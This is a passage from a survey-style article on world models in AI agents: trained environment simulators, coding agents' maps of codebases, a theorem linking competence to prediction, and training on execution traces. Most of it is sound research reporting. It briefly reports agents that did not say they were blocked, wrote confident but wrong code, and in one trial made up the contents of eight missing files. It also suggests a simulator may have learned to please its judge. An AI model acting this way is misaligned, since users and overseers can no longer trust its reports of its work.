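| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 | – |

Training made a small model far more accurate than a much stronger prompted one. Part of that gap comes from wording, because a prompted model can understand what will happen and still phrase it differently. Giving GPT-5 three examples raised its accuracy in TextWorld from 9% to 44%, probably more by teaching it the game's style than its rules. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulators also received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see. Their near-perfect scores therefore show that a model can learn the rules of a small world, but don't show that it can guess hidden facts.

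The last column gives the consistency ratio, which measures performance over whole sessions. An agent carries out a task inside the simulator, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the share of tasks that succeed in the replay, divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio near 1 means that working in the simulator barely lowered the agent's success rate.

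If a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct steps in a row is *pⁿ*. At 98% accuracy, the chance of 50 correct steps in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.87% | 99% | 94% | 77% |

The top and bottom rows use the ALFWorld accuracies of Claude with three examples and of the trained Qwen model.

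Real sessions can go better or worse than this calculation predicts. They can go better because many errors are harmless. The trained model got only 70.6% of TextWorld steps exactly right, which would give a 3% chance of ten correct steps in a row, yet its consistency ratio was 0.92. Most of its errors must have been differences in wording or details that did not affect the agent's plan.

Other errors invalidate the steps that follow. Long and colleagues ran the same replay test with a simulator that relied on prompting alone. In ALFWorld, the agent completed 97% of its tasks inside the simulation, but only 3% of them succeeded when replayed in the real environment. The agent completed 93% when it worked in the real environment directly. In SciWorld, the success rate was 92.5% in simulation and 45% on replay.

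In one ALFWorld session, the agent typed `put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1`, which ALFWorld doesn't accept. The real game answers "Nothing happens," but the simulator replied that the box was now on the table. Its later responses were consistent with this error, so the agent could pick up a second box and finish the task in the simulation, while in the real game it was still holding the first one. The independence assumption fails badly here because a simulator that wrongly accepts `put` will probably accept it every time, and most ALFWorld tasks involve putting something somewhere.

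The trained simulators had learned from sessions by GPT-4o and did worse with agents that behaved differently. In a SciWorld experiment with less training data, GPT-4o mini had a consistency ratio of 0.49. Replacing the GPT-4o sessions with the same number from four different agents raised it to 0.81.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a trained simulator helps agents. In WebShop, a purchase ends the session, so they had each agent simulate the purchase first and keep shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to two checks, the success rate rose for all seven agents, from 51% to 53% for GPT-5 and from 18% to 33% for GPT-4 Turbo. Allowing more checks did not reliably help. The simulator had also learned to predict task success, so it may have helped more by judging purchases than by modeling the website. Simulated sessions were about as useful as real ones for training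 a small agent, and practice at predicting responses improved its later reinforcement learning.

### Imagining web pages before clicking

Letting a language model simulate its options became popular with web agents in 2024. Yu Gu and colleagues built WebDreamer, which prompts a language model to describe the result of each possible action and then scores the predictions. Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues built WMA, which trains a separate model to predict how a page will change. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that WebDreamer raised the success rate of a GPT-4o web agent from 26% to 37%. The WMA study found that agents chose far better when they saw the true outcome of each action, but that a prompted simulator could do worse than no simulation.

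These studies tested the value of simulation by removing it, which also removed the extra text about each option. Chen and Chen kept the text and varied its content. They tested three open-weight models (8 to 31 billion parameters) on 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, each with four possible actions. Models chose the best action 8 to 11 percentage points more often when shown the true outcomes. Showing them their own predictions changed that rate by at most 1.2 points in either direction.

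These choices depended mostly on whether an action would work at all, and the models' predictions of this were either poor or added little to how they had already ranked the actions. Llama-3.1-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. In one case, the agent was already at a bin when it considered going there. It predicted that it would arrive and find the CD it was looking for, but the actual response was "Nothing happens." The two larger models did predict some failures, but mostly for actions they had already ranked last. This optimism resembles the tendency to predict that tests will pass. GPT-5.4's 89% on terminal errors suggests that stronger models are less prone to it, although those errors were chosen for being predictable.

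### What a model cannot know without looking

A model can predict some parts of a response from the command and general knowledge of computers. *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (Ragsdale and Boppana, 2026) gives the example of a command that prints a file's size in a fixed format, with the output `size=128`. The text `size=` is in the command, but 128 depends on the file. The paper's method supplies the recurring text as a template and has a small trained model fill the gaps. With the best available template, this made predictions much more accurate when the gaps were short, but it did not help when they were long, because most of the difficulty was in predicting the content that varies.

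Other parts follow from the session but take several steps to derive. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes an agent that runs `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`, which fetches data from a local server and formats it. The trained simulator inferred that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started and nothing was listening on port 3000. `curl` would therefore fail silently, and the formatter would receive empty input and report a specific error. Each step could be inferred from the transcript or from knowledge of the tools. The checks on earlier changes suggest that general models often miss such steps when simulating a terminal.

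Long and colleagues built a simulator that keeps an explicit record of the current state and consults notes made from earlier recorded sessions. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's terminal score from 55.8 to 65.4 without further training. The notes added about 18 points on tasks that also appeared in the recordings, compared with 4 on other tasks, so a good part of the benefit came from notes that contained the answer or something close to it.

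Reasoning alone cannot reveal the contents of an unread file, today's search results or what another user has just changed. A model can only guess at these, though its guesses may beat chance. When Qwen3.8-27B imagined finding the object it needed in a particular place in ALFWorld, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for places in general. But observing the real environment is far more effective. In WebShop, starting the trained simulator from real search results raised the consistency ratio for a GPT-4o agent from 0.56 to nearly 1.

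Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, let a simulator read the real environment, but not change it, before predicting a response. They compared this with a simulator that received a fixed description. Agents made plans inside each simulation, and the researchers then tested those plans in the real environment. For GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 5% to 49% on customer-service tasks at an online shop, and from 21% to 82% on the easiest tasks in a set of everyday apps. Part of the gain came from the new simulator's ability to run Python code.

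Each look-up may also depend on the result of the previous one. For example, a customer's record may name an account, the account may name a policy, and the policy may contain the exception that determines the response. If each of three look-ups points to one of ten possible next items, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible paths. A simulator that reads one item at a time needs at most four reads, but one that must choose all its reads in advance needs more than 900 to be right 95% of the time.

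A simulator with full read access still has to track state. If an agent's plan begins by deleting a file, the real directory still lists that file while the plan is being simulated, so the simulator has to record the simulated deletion and apply it to everything it reads afterwards.

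## Do agents form an accurate map of a codebase?

A coding agent can open any file in a codebase, but it usually reads only a small part of a large one. Before it changes a file, it needs to know how that file connects to the rest of the code. Human programmers have the same problem, and psychologists were studying how they deal with it long before coding agents existed.

### What programmers learn from reading code

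In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) tested 80 professional programmers on very short programs. The 40 who had scored highest and lowest then came back for a more realistic task, studying a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to track the space for cables in its building designs. After 45 minutes they answered questions from memory, then spent half an hour modifying the program and answered a second set.

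In the first set of questions, the programmers made the fewest errors about the order in which steps run, and more about what the program was for. After the modification, they did best on its purpose and on how data moves through it, and made more errors about the order of steps. Their written summaries mostly described the steps in terms of files and searches, but the purpose in terms of cables and buildings. Pennington suggests that programmers first build a model of the text and later build one of what the program does in the real world. The second model took a long time working with the program to form, and neither was complete. After 45 minutes, even the stronger group got about 40% of the questions wrong, after correcting for guessing.

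Naur (1985) went further in *Programming as Theory Building*, arguing that this understanding is the main product of programming and the program text is secondary. Naur called it a "theory", following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the word for knowledge that lets a person do something well and also explain and defend it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, justify how it is written, and extend the program in keeping with its design.

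Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group set out to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated source code and extensive design documents, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

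Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running. He called reviving the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and thought a new team should usually write a new program instead. By this standard, an agent is always trying to revive a dead program when it starts work on an unfamiliar codebase without the people who wrote it.

### Mapping thirty modules in twenty actions

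*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tests whether agents can work out how the parts of a codebase connect. Sapunov generated the codebases automatically in order to know the right answers. The experiments use three Python programs that process data in a series of stages. Each has 27 to 30 modules (files of code) and 70 to 84 dependencies between them. The files have uninformative names such as `mod_a.py`, and some modules are leftovers that the program doesn't use.

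The dependencies are of four kinds. The last two columns show how many of each kind the two best agents found.

| Dependency | Share of all | How a reader can find it | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 67% | Read the import statements | 69% | 56% |
| Function call | 17% | Read the bodies of functions | 15% | 15% |
| Wiring through a settings file | 9% | Combine the settings with the code that loads them | 100% | 100% |
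| Data flow | 7% | Work out which module uses another's output | 31% | 0% |

The third kind leaves no import statement to find. Suppose that a settings file, `pipeline_config.json`, contains `{"stages": ["mod_c", "mod_a"]}`, and that `registry.py` contains these lines:

```
names = json.load(open("pipeline_config.json"))["stages"]
stages = [importlib.import_module("stages." + n) for n in names]
```

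The second line loads each module on the list, first `stages/mod_c.py` and then `stages/mod_a.py`. So `registry.py` depends on both, although neither name appears in that file. It doesn't depend on `mod_b.py`, which is in the same directory but not on the list. An agent that only followed import statements could conclude that nothing uses `mod_a.py` and delete it, and the program would crash the next time it ran.

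Each agent gets 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word. After every three actions, the harness prompts it to write its current map in a fixed format, including the modules, their dependencies and any design rules it has found. Writing the map doesn't count toward the 20 actions.

Sapunov ran six closed models and three simple exploration programs that extract every import from the files they open. The F1 score for dependencies combines the first two columns.

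| Explorer | Listed ones correct (%) | Real ones listed (%) | F1, dependencies | F1, design rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78 | 60 | 0.676 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 50 | 0.664 | 0.778 |
| Program: settings files first, then imports | 74 | 48 | 0.577 | 0 |
| Program: random files | 100 | 37 | 0.538 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 37 | 0.470 | 0.517 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 21 | 0.321 | 0.423 |
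| Program: follow imports | 100 | 17 | 0.293 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14 | 0.242 | 0.376 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 8 | 0.147 | 0.125 |

In a codebase with 70 dependencies, these figures would mean about 42 correct entries and 12 wrong ones for GPT-5.3-Codex, and 35 correct and at most one wrong for Claude. These maps are fairly good given that the budget let each agent open only about half of the files. GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 rose only to 0.737 when Sapunov chose the most connected files for it.

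The other four models did worse than a program that opens files at random, even though they opened nearly as many files. They evidently left out many dependencies that they had seen.

Strict scoring explains some of the errors. An agent gets no credit for writing `base.py::StageBase` where the answer key has `base.py`. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 40 wrong dependencies. Sapunov counts only two of them as invented and attributes 18 to confusion between importing a function and calling it. A clearer prompt raised Gemini's F1 by 0.14 but barely changed Claude's.

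Each codebase also contains 15 or 16 planted design rules. One rule, enforced by a test file, is that the stages may not import each other directly. Some of the rules record why the code is arranged as it is, so they come closer to Naur's theory than a list of imports does. Every model scored zero on the planted rules with the first version of the prompt. The scores in the table come from lenient matching and a later version of the prompt, which defined every field and gave a worked example for each type of rule. Those examples showed the models what to look for, so the scores are weak evidence of whether an agent would notice such a rule unprompted.

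### Dependencies that vanish from the map

The repeated requests show how each map developed. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude steadily added to their maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.33 after nine actions, then dropped 12 correct dependencies in a single update, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never dropped a correct dependency. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five modules it had looked at most recently. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its map of one codebase intact, but its map of another ended up with no dependencies.

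The earlier maps stayed in the transcript, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could have copied the 12 dependencies from its previous answer, and "forgetting" may be the wrong word for leaving them out. Sapunov suggests that some models write a new summary of the codebase each time instead of updating the previous one. A model might also encode a dependency without writing it down. Nobody has checked the activations for this. The probes that Silva and colleagues trained on agents test whether the code works, not which files depend on which.

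To test whether writing maps helps, Sapunov compared agents whose maps stayed in the transcript, agents that wrote only a final map, and agents that wrote maps along the way but had each one deleted by the harness. On dependencies, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676, 0.538 and 0.464 in these setups, so it seems to use its old maps as notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.469, 0.480 and 0.401, so it did no better with saved maps than with only a final one. Its score for design rules rose from 0.273 with only a final map to 0.516 with saved maps, and Sapunov credits the saved maps. But it also scored 0.481 when the harness deleted them, so the early requests for maps may have prompted the model to look for those rules while it explored.

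Sapunov also gave two of the models all the files at once. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.457, compared with 0.676 when it explored, and Sapunov suggests that so many files overwhelmed it. However, it wrote only one map in that condition, so the fairer comparison is with the 0.538 it scored when it explored and wrote only a final map. The remaining difference is smaller than the variation between codebases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better with all the files, scoring 0.696 against 0.480 when it explored. It also did better with the files that GPT-5.3-Codex had chosen to open than with those it chose itself, which suggests that its lower score was partly due to how it explored.

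These results are preliminary. Sapunov ran each model only once per codebase, and all six models date from early 2026 or before. The codebases shared one kind of architecture and had no documentation. Sapunov says in a plain-language account, *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, that real codebases are 10 to 100 times the size of those tested. The experiments don't test whether an agent corrects its map when the code changes.

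### Whether a fact is available

An agent doesn't need a complete map to make one correct edit. It needs the facts that this edit depends on. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, studied where agents get them. A fact can be in the model's context, meaning the text it currently receives, or the model may remember it from training. The researchers count the facts that are in neither place and call the result coherence debt:

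*D* = | *C* \ (*R* ∪ *K*) |,

where *C* is the set of facts the edit requires, *R* the facts in the context and *K* the facts the model remembers. If an edit requires four facts, and the agent has read two of them and remembers a third, *D* is 1.

The researchers invented four software libraries to control what models could remember, then asked models to update code from version 1 to version 2 of each. Seven model families, some closed and some open-weight, first attempted this without seeing any files, and none met any of the 12 requirements in 154 trials. When the prompt included the rules and source files, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine requirements, though only five of the families took part in this test.

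The researchers also tested models' updates to code that uses a real library, Pydantic, which is a popular Python tool for checking data. Without seeing any files, the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests in 32 of 36 trials. After the researchers renamed everything in the library without changing what it does, the models passed only 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials, the same 24 for all seven model families. Those tests mostly concern ordinary application code, which a model can write without knowing the new names. An agent that seems to understand a codebase may therefore be drawing on its memory of the libraries the code uses.

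The next experiment used agents with tools. The researchers built a codebase with eight groups of files, each tied together by one random value and checked by four tests. Then they removed some of the values. With 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 values missing, the median agent passed 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0 tests. Each missing value accounted for exactly four failures, in the tests that depended on it. The groups were independent by design, so the main finding is that the agents didn't damage the rest of the code while trying to fill in the missing values. In a real codebase, one missing fact could affect far more.

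How far back a fact appeared in the context had no measurable effect on how well agents used it. In one test, they used a value equally well when it was next to the edit and when it was 128,000 characters away. In another, they followed sixteen rules, stated once at the start, through as many as 96 unrelated tasks and about 140,000 tokens. Success was near its maximum in both tests, so they rule out only large effects of distance. The first test also covered only three model families.

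The facts in these tests also never changed, which makes them the easiest kind of state to track, like variables written once. Frontier models lost track of values that were updated repeatedly in long sequences. An agent that has edited one function five times is closer to this second case, because its transcript may contain every old version of the function.

An agent with a good map of a codebase should at least be able to tell when a fact is missing. The researchers removed all eight values and counted how often each agent reported that it was blocked. Claude Opus did so in all 8 trials, Claude Fable in 6, Claude Sonnet in 2 and Claude Haiku in 1. GPT-5 never did so in 8 trials, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 never did so in 6. Both wrote confident but wrong code instead. In one trial, an agent created all eight missing files and made up their contents.

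On SWE-bench Verified, Mohammadi and colleagues measured the share of files linked by imports to each edited file that the agent had recently read. Across 122 runs, this share didn't predict whether the agent succeeded (its AUC was about 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). The models may already know the benchmark's popular open-source projects from training. Imports are also a poor guide to what an edit requires, capturing only 40% of the true dependencies in the tasks that the researchers built themselves.

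### Does an agent have a theory of the program?

Programmers disagree about whether any of this amounts to a theory in Naur's sense. An essay on the programming site ratfactor argues that language models only appear to have one, because people develop a theory by doing the work, while a model trains on the finished text, which can never contain the theory. The argument is stronger against a model alone than against an agent, which opens files, runs the program and sees what happens.

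Researchers also disagree about whether documents can convey a theory at all. Miller defends Naur's claim that they can't, and traces it to Ryle's division of knowledge into two kinds. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that well-written prose conveys a theory very effectively. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's position. It says that agents retain nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code, where a machine can run and check it.

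Sean Goedecke argues in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* that agents probably build theories, at least local ones. In their logs, agents form a hypothesis about how a system works, test it and revise it, and they sometimes find a bug before Goedecke does. Goedecke allows that they may instead be matching the code to similar programs in their training data. In Goedecke's experience, they do well on common kinds of application, but they might struggle with something truly unusual. The renamed library somewhat supports this suspicion.

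Goedecke reviews agents' work much as the first group in Naur's compiler story reviewed the second group's patches. Only about 10% of what the agents produce ends up in the finished work, and most of the rest fails because it doesn't fit Goedecke's picture of the system.

The experiments above can't settle the question, because they test facts and rules that someone could write down. Naur's second group had those in its documents and still didn't see how to use them. Passing tests isn't enough evidence either. Naur accepted that a patch can work correctly and still ignore the design, and in the compiler the damage from such patches built up over years. A fairer test would give an agent a long series of changes to make to one program and ask the program's designers whether each change fits the design.

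### Notes, memory files and longer contexts

Goedecke thinks the bigger problem is that agents can't keep the theories they build. A human programmer who spends an hour learning a program still knows much of it the next day, but an agent starts every session with only the code and whatever someone has written down.

Many projects therefore keep a file of conventions for agents to read. In 39 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that contradicted working code in the same project. The agents followed the standard every time, even when it required worse practice, such as storing money in a format prone to rounding errors. In another experiment, agents made the better choice in 100% of decisions with a correct standard, 33% with only good code to learn from, and 0% with a standard that required the worse practice. An outdated file is therefore worse than none, since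 agents can still learn something from the code alone. The same could happen with notes that an agent leaves for later sessions, if nobody updates them when the code changes.

A longer context postpones the loss. Goedecke imagines a context long enough to hold weeks of changes in a single run, or agents that store what they learn by modifying their own weights. The results on distance suggest that agents could still use old facts in a long context, including outdated ones. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that nothing marks which of two conflicting versions of a fact is current. They propose that the harness record each fact's source and file version, and discard the fact once the file changes.

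Agents also differ widely in how many tokens they use to rebuild the map. Mohammadi and colleagues compared six combinations of model and harness on tasks that all of them completed perfectly. Peak context size varied by a factor of only 1.8, but the total number of tokens processed varied by a factor of 12.8. The run that processed the fewest tokens made 5 tool calls and the run that processed the most made 79, with the whole conversation sent again at each step. When the researchers withheld half of the facts, the agents that used more tokens recovered almost nothing extra.

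## Does a better world model make a better agent?

Language models predict the behaviour of short programs well, that of terminals less well, and that of large codebases only in part. Experiments with real models have had mixed results on whether better predictions make better agents, although there is a proof that one idealised kind of agent must predict accurately to be broadly competent.

### A theorem about general agents

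*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, meaning an approximation of the environment's transition function. The proof applies to agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time, and some sequence of actions must lead from any state to any other.

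A goal can be a chain of subgoals, such as eventually reaching one state and then moving straight to another, or a choice between several chains. Its depth *n* is the length of the longest chain. The theorem concerns an agent that, on every goal up to this depth, succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate *P̂* with

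|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

For an even chance (*P* = 0.5) and a depth of 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.075 if the agent is 90% as successful as the best. If the agent is only 10% as successful, the same guarantee requires a depth of 901.

The method recovers *P̂* by, in effect, offering the agent bets. Suppose a flaky test passes 70% of the time, for reasons outside the agent's control. The agent must create a file called either `low` or `high` and then run the test ten times. If it chose `low`, the agent succeeds when at most *r* runs pass, and if it chose `high`, the agent succeeds when more than *r* do. The experimenter sets this task for every *r* from 0 to 10 and looks only at which file the agent creates.

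| *r* | Chance that `low` wins | Chance that `high` wins | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | `high` |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | `high` |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | `low` |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | `low` |

An optimal agent switches from `high` to `low` at *r* = 7. That is the right place to switch only if the pass rate is between about 0.64 and 0.74, so an experimenter who knows nothing about the test can estimate its pass rate from the agent's choices. With a hundred runs instead of ten, the range is only about 0.01 wide. A weaker agent may not switch at exactly the right place. If it only has to do half as well as the best agent, it can choose the wrong file at *r* = 6 or 7, but not at 5 or 8.

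Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

### What the theorem leaves open

The assumption already contains much of the conclusion, since an agent that bets well at every value of *r* must have the pass rate in some form. The proof doesn't specify the form, so a table listing the right file for each *r* would qualify, like the tic-tac-toe table that hardly anyone would say contains a model of the game. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

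The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If the true probability of a crash is 0.001, the error bound for the 90% agent at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times as large. The agent's model could therefore give the crash a probability of zero.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent doesn't need a world model if all its goals concern the result of its next action. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. For example, an agent choosing between two commands to restart a server picks the one that works more often, whether the success rates are 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%, so its choice doesn't reveal those rates.

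Software doesn't meet several of the assumptions. An agent never sees the whole state of a computer, and other processes can change that state. An agent also can't get from every state to every other, because it can't recover a deleted file that has no backup.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and when it chooses at random, provided *δ* is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between `low` and `high` would always do at least half as well as the best, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes shows that very simple bets are enough, such as whether the next three runs will all pass or the next two will both fail.

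But Cifuentes objects to reading too much into the extension to hidden states. The goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden state at all. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time. After its first choice, the agent can act at random until the right situation comes up, and the result might be false if slowness were penalized. Both points matter for coding agents, because people judge these agents by results they can see and care how long the agents take.

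### Running the code instead

The bets also differ from ordinary programming in that the agent must commit before it has seen the test run even once, whereas a coding agent would normally run the test many times and then choose. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the view that an agent that can run code needs little internal prediction.

Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model is an early version of the view that an agent can run code instead of predicting its result. Running a function takes milliseconds and gives the right answer, including any effect of installed packages or settings that the agent has never read. Errors accumulate when an agent simulates a session, whereas real output corrects it at every step. The agent in the Codoku pilot study solved every CRUXEval task using an open-weight model, without any improvement to the model's own ability to trace code.

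The extreme form of the argument fails because an agent has to choose what to run. A file can be edited in endless ways, and an agent with no idea of their effects could only try edits at random. A more defensible claim is that once a model predicts well enough to propose sensible edits, better prediction adds little that a test run wouldn't provide. One can test this by training a model to predict program behavior better and seeing whether it also gets better at fixing bugs.

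### Training on execution traces

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) describes running this experiment while building its open-weight, 32-billion-parameter model of the same name. The team expected prediction to help because a programmer has to understand what code does as well as what it looks like. After general training on 8 trillion tokens, CWM trained on another 5 trillion, 30% of which were world-modelling data.

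Part of that data was execution traces. The team ran over 120 million Python functions, recorded the values of the local variables at each line, and trained the model to predict them from the code. It also traced the test suites of real codebases and had another model rewrite many of the traces in English.

The other part was 3 million recorded sessions in which an agent worked on bugs in real codebases. Some bugs came from public issue reports, and the team planted others, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement. The team kept failed sessions because they also show how the environment responds.

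To measure the effect of each kind of data, the team trained four smaller models, each with 8 billion parameters. One had no special data, and the others added one source at a time, starting with records of code changes from GitHub pull requests.

| Data added | CRUXEval outputs predicted (%) | SWE-bench Verified solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and execution traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
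| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 22.1 |

Execution traces improved output prediction by 29 points but did not improve bug fixing. This is probably the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that a better world model makes a better agent. The result should be read with caution because the models were small and solved few tasks. The team also tested them before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the tests would not show a benefit that appears only afterwards.

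Training on the agent sessions did help, by 3.7 points, or about 18 of the 500 tasks. But the model trained on both the agent's actions and the computer's responses, so it may have improved by imitating the actions rather than by learning to predict the responses. To measure what prediction contributes, the team could train two models on the same sessions, leave out the training signal from the responses for one of them, and compare the results. This would be a small change to the training setup, because the team already left out that signal for a random half of the responses.

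The finished CWM predicted 87.7% of CRUXEval outputs when it wrote out a full trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language, which took more than twice as many tokens. Both figures are above the 85.0% reported in *Debugging code world models*. But Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, matched CWM's 94% on predicting whether a program ever stops. CWM was slightly better at working out how a program's running time grows with the size of its input, but worse at working out how its memory use grows. It also did badly when Bogomolov and Zharov asked it for the actual time and memory that real tests need.

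On SWE-bench Verified, CWM solved 53.9% of the tasks in a single attempt. Choosing the most common fix from many attempts at each task raised this to 58.4%. CWM did best, at 65.8%, when it also wrote new tests and the team ran 16 candidate fixes against them. So even though CWM was trained to predict execution, running the candidates was a better way to choose between them than picking the most common one.

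CWM's success also depended on familiar tools. In two other teams' harnesses, its success rate fell to between 36% and 43%. A command has the same effect whichever harness sends it, so a good model of the terminal should be useful in any of them. The drop suggests that much of CWM's skill lies in using particular tools, though differences between the harnesses may also have lowered its score.

### Practice in a simulated environment

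A world model separate from the agent can also help, by simulating an environment for the agent to practise in. The Qwen Team built its simulators for this purpose and trained them on more than 10 million recorded sessions, first teaching them to continue the sessions, then teaching them to reason about each response before predicting it, and finally using reinforcement learning.

According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, this training raised the 35-billion-parameter model's average score on the team's own simulation benchmark by 8.7 points, from 47.7 to 56.4. The 397-billion-parameter model gained 4.0 points, from 54.7 to 58.7. The larger model started out better at simulation, so it may have had less to learn.

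In a separate experiment, the team applied the reinforcement-learning stage to a model with no earlier world-model training and used only terminal data. Its score rose in all four text-based domains:

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering tools | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to outside services | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that the model learned general principles, such as how errors spread and how changes build up over a session. That may be part of it, but terminal sessions contain little information about what a search engine will return, and the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps. The model may mostly have learned to present predictions the way the judge rewards.

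To test whether agents benefit, the team took a few real sessions from OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for everyday work such as email and scheduling, and expanded them into 4,000 simulated environments. It then used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter agent in these environments, using two simulators.

| Simulator used for training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
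| No simulated training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Here a better world model did produce a better agent. The general model was nearly useless as a simulator, while the trained one raised both scores. But the world model was a separate system, and the agent didn't use it during the tests.

A simulator can also help agents by departing from reality in chosen ways. In other experiments, the team instructed the simulator to return, for example, incomplete results or occasional errors, so that the agent had to practise recovering. It also had search agents practise in invented worlds, where they could not answer from memory and had to use the search tool. With this kind of control over the simulation, agents reached 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained on a live search engine. But the team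 found that without a detailed description of the starting state, both the simulator's accuracy and its benefit to agents decline.

The Qwen Team's other use of world-model training comes closer to improving an agent's internal model. The team first trained the agent itself to predict the environment's responses, then trained it to act. It reports that this warm-up improved results on seven agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Li, Wang and colleagues had found a similar benefit in text-only environments. However, the Qwen Team notes that predicting responses also exercises general reasoning, knowledge and long-context handling. An agent could improve in all of these without predicting the results of its actions while it works.

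### Games in which every action counts

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out what the actions do and what the goal is, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. The player can experiment, but doing so lowers its score, so a good world model ought to help.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four designs of coding agent on the 25 public games. All of them used OpenAI's closed models in the same harness, with access to Python, but their instructions differed:

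- The textual agent keeps a description of the game's rules in words.
- The executable agent must also write and maintain a program that simulates the game.
- The simplification agent gets additional prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
- The verification agent must also make its program reproduce every observation so far exactly, and it starts with templates and checking tools.

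The main study tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The verification agent came first in all four settings, though sometimes only narrowly and while using far more resources. Requiring a program without the verification agent's checks was less useful. With GPT-5.5, the textual agent did better than the executable one at both effort levels. Simplification helped in three of the four settings. A stronger model or more reasoning effort often mattered more than the agent's design.

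Rodionov then ran the textual and verification agents with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The verification agent completed every level at the two highest effort settings, using fewer than half as many actions as the human players. The textual agent also completed every level at the highest setting, with 41% fewer actions than the humans. The strongest model could play efficiently without maintaining a simulator, but with one it used fewer actions and could complete every level at a lower effort setting.

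GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were published, so its training data may have included them. Rodionov also ran each combination in the main study only once per game. Most importantly, the study compares different ways of keeping a world model, not agents with and without one, because the textual agent also has a theory of the rules and can write throwaway scripts to test it. The most reliable way was to check the model against everything the agent had seen.

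### When one run takes hours

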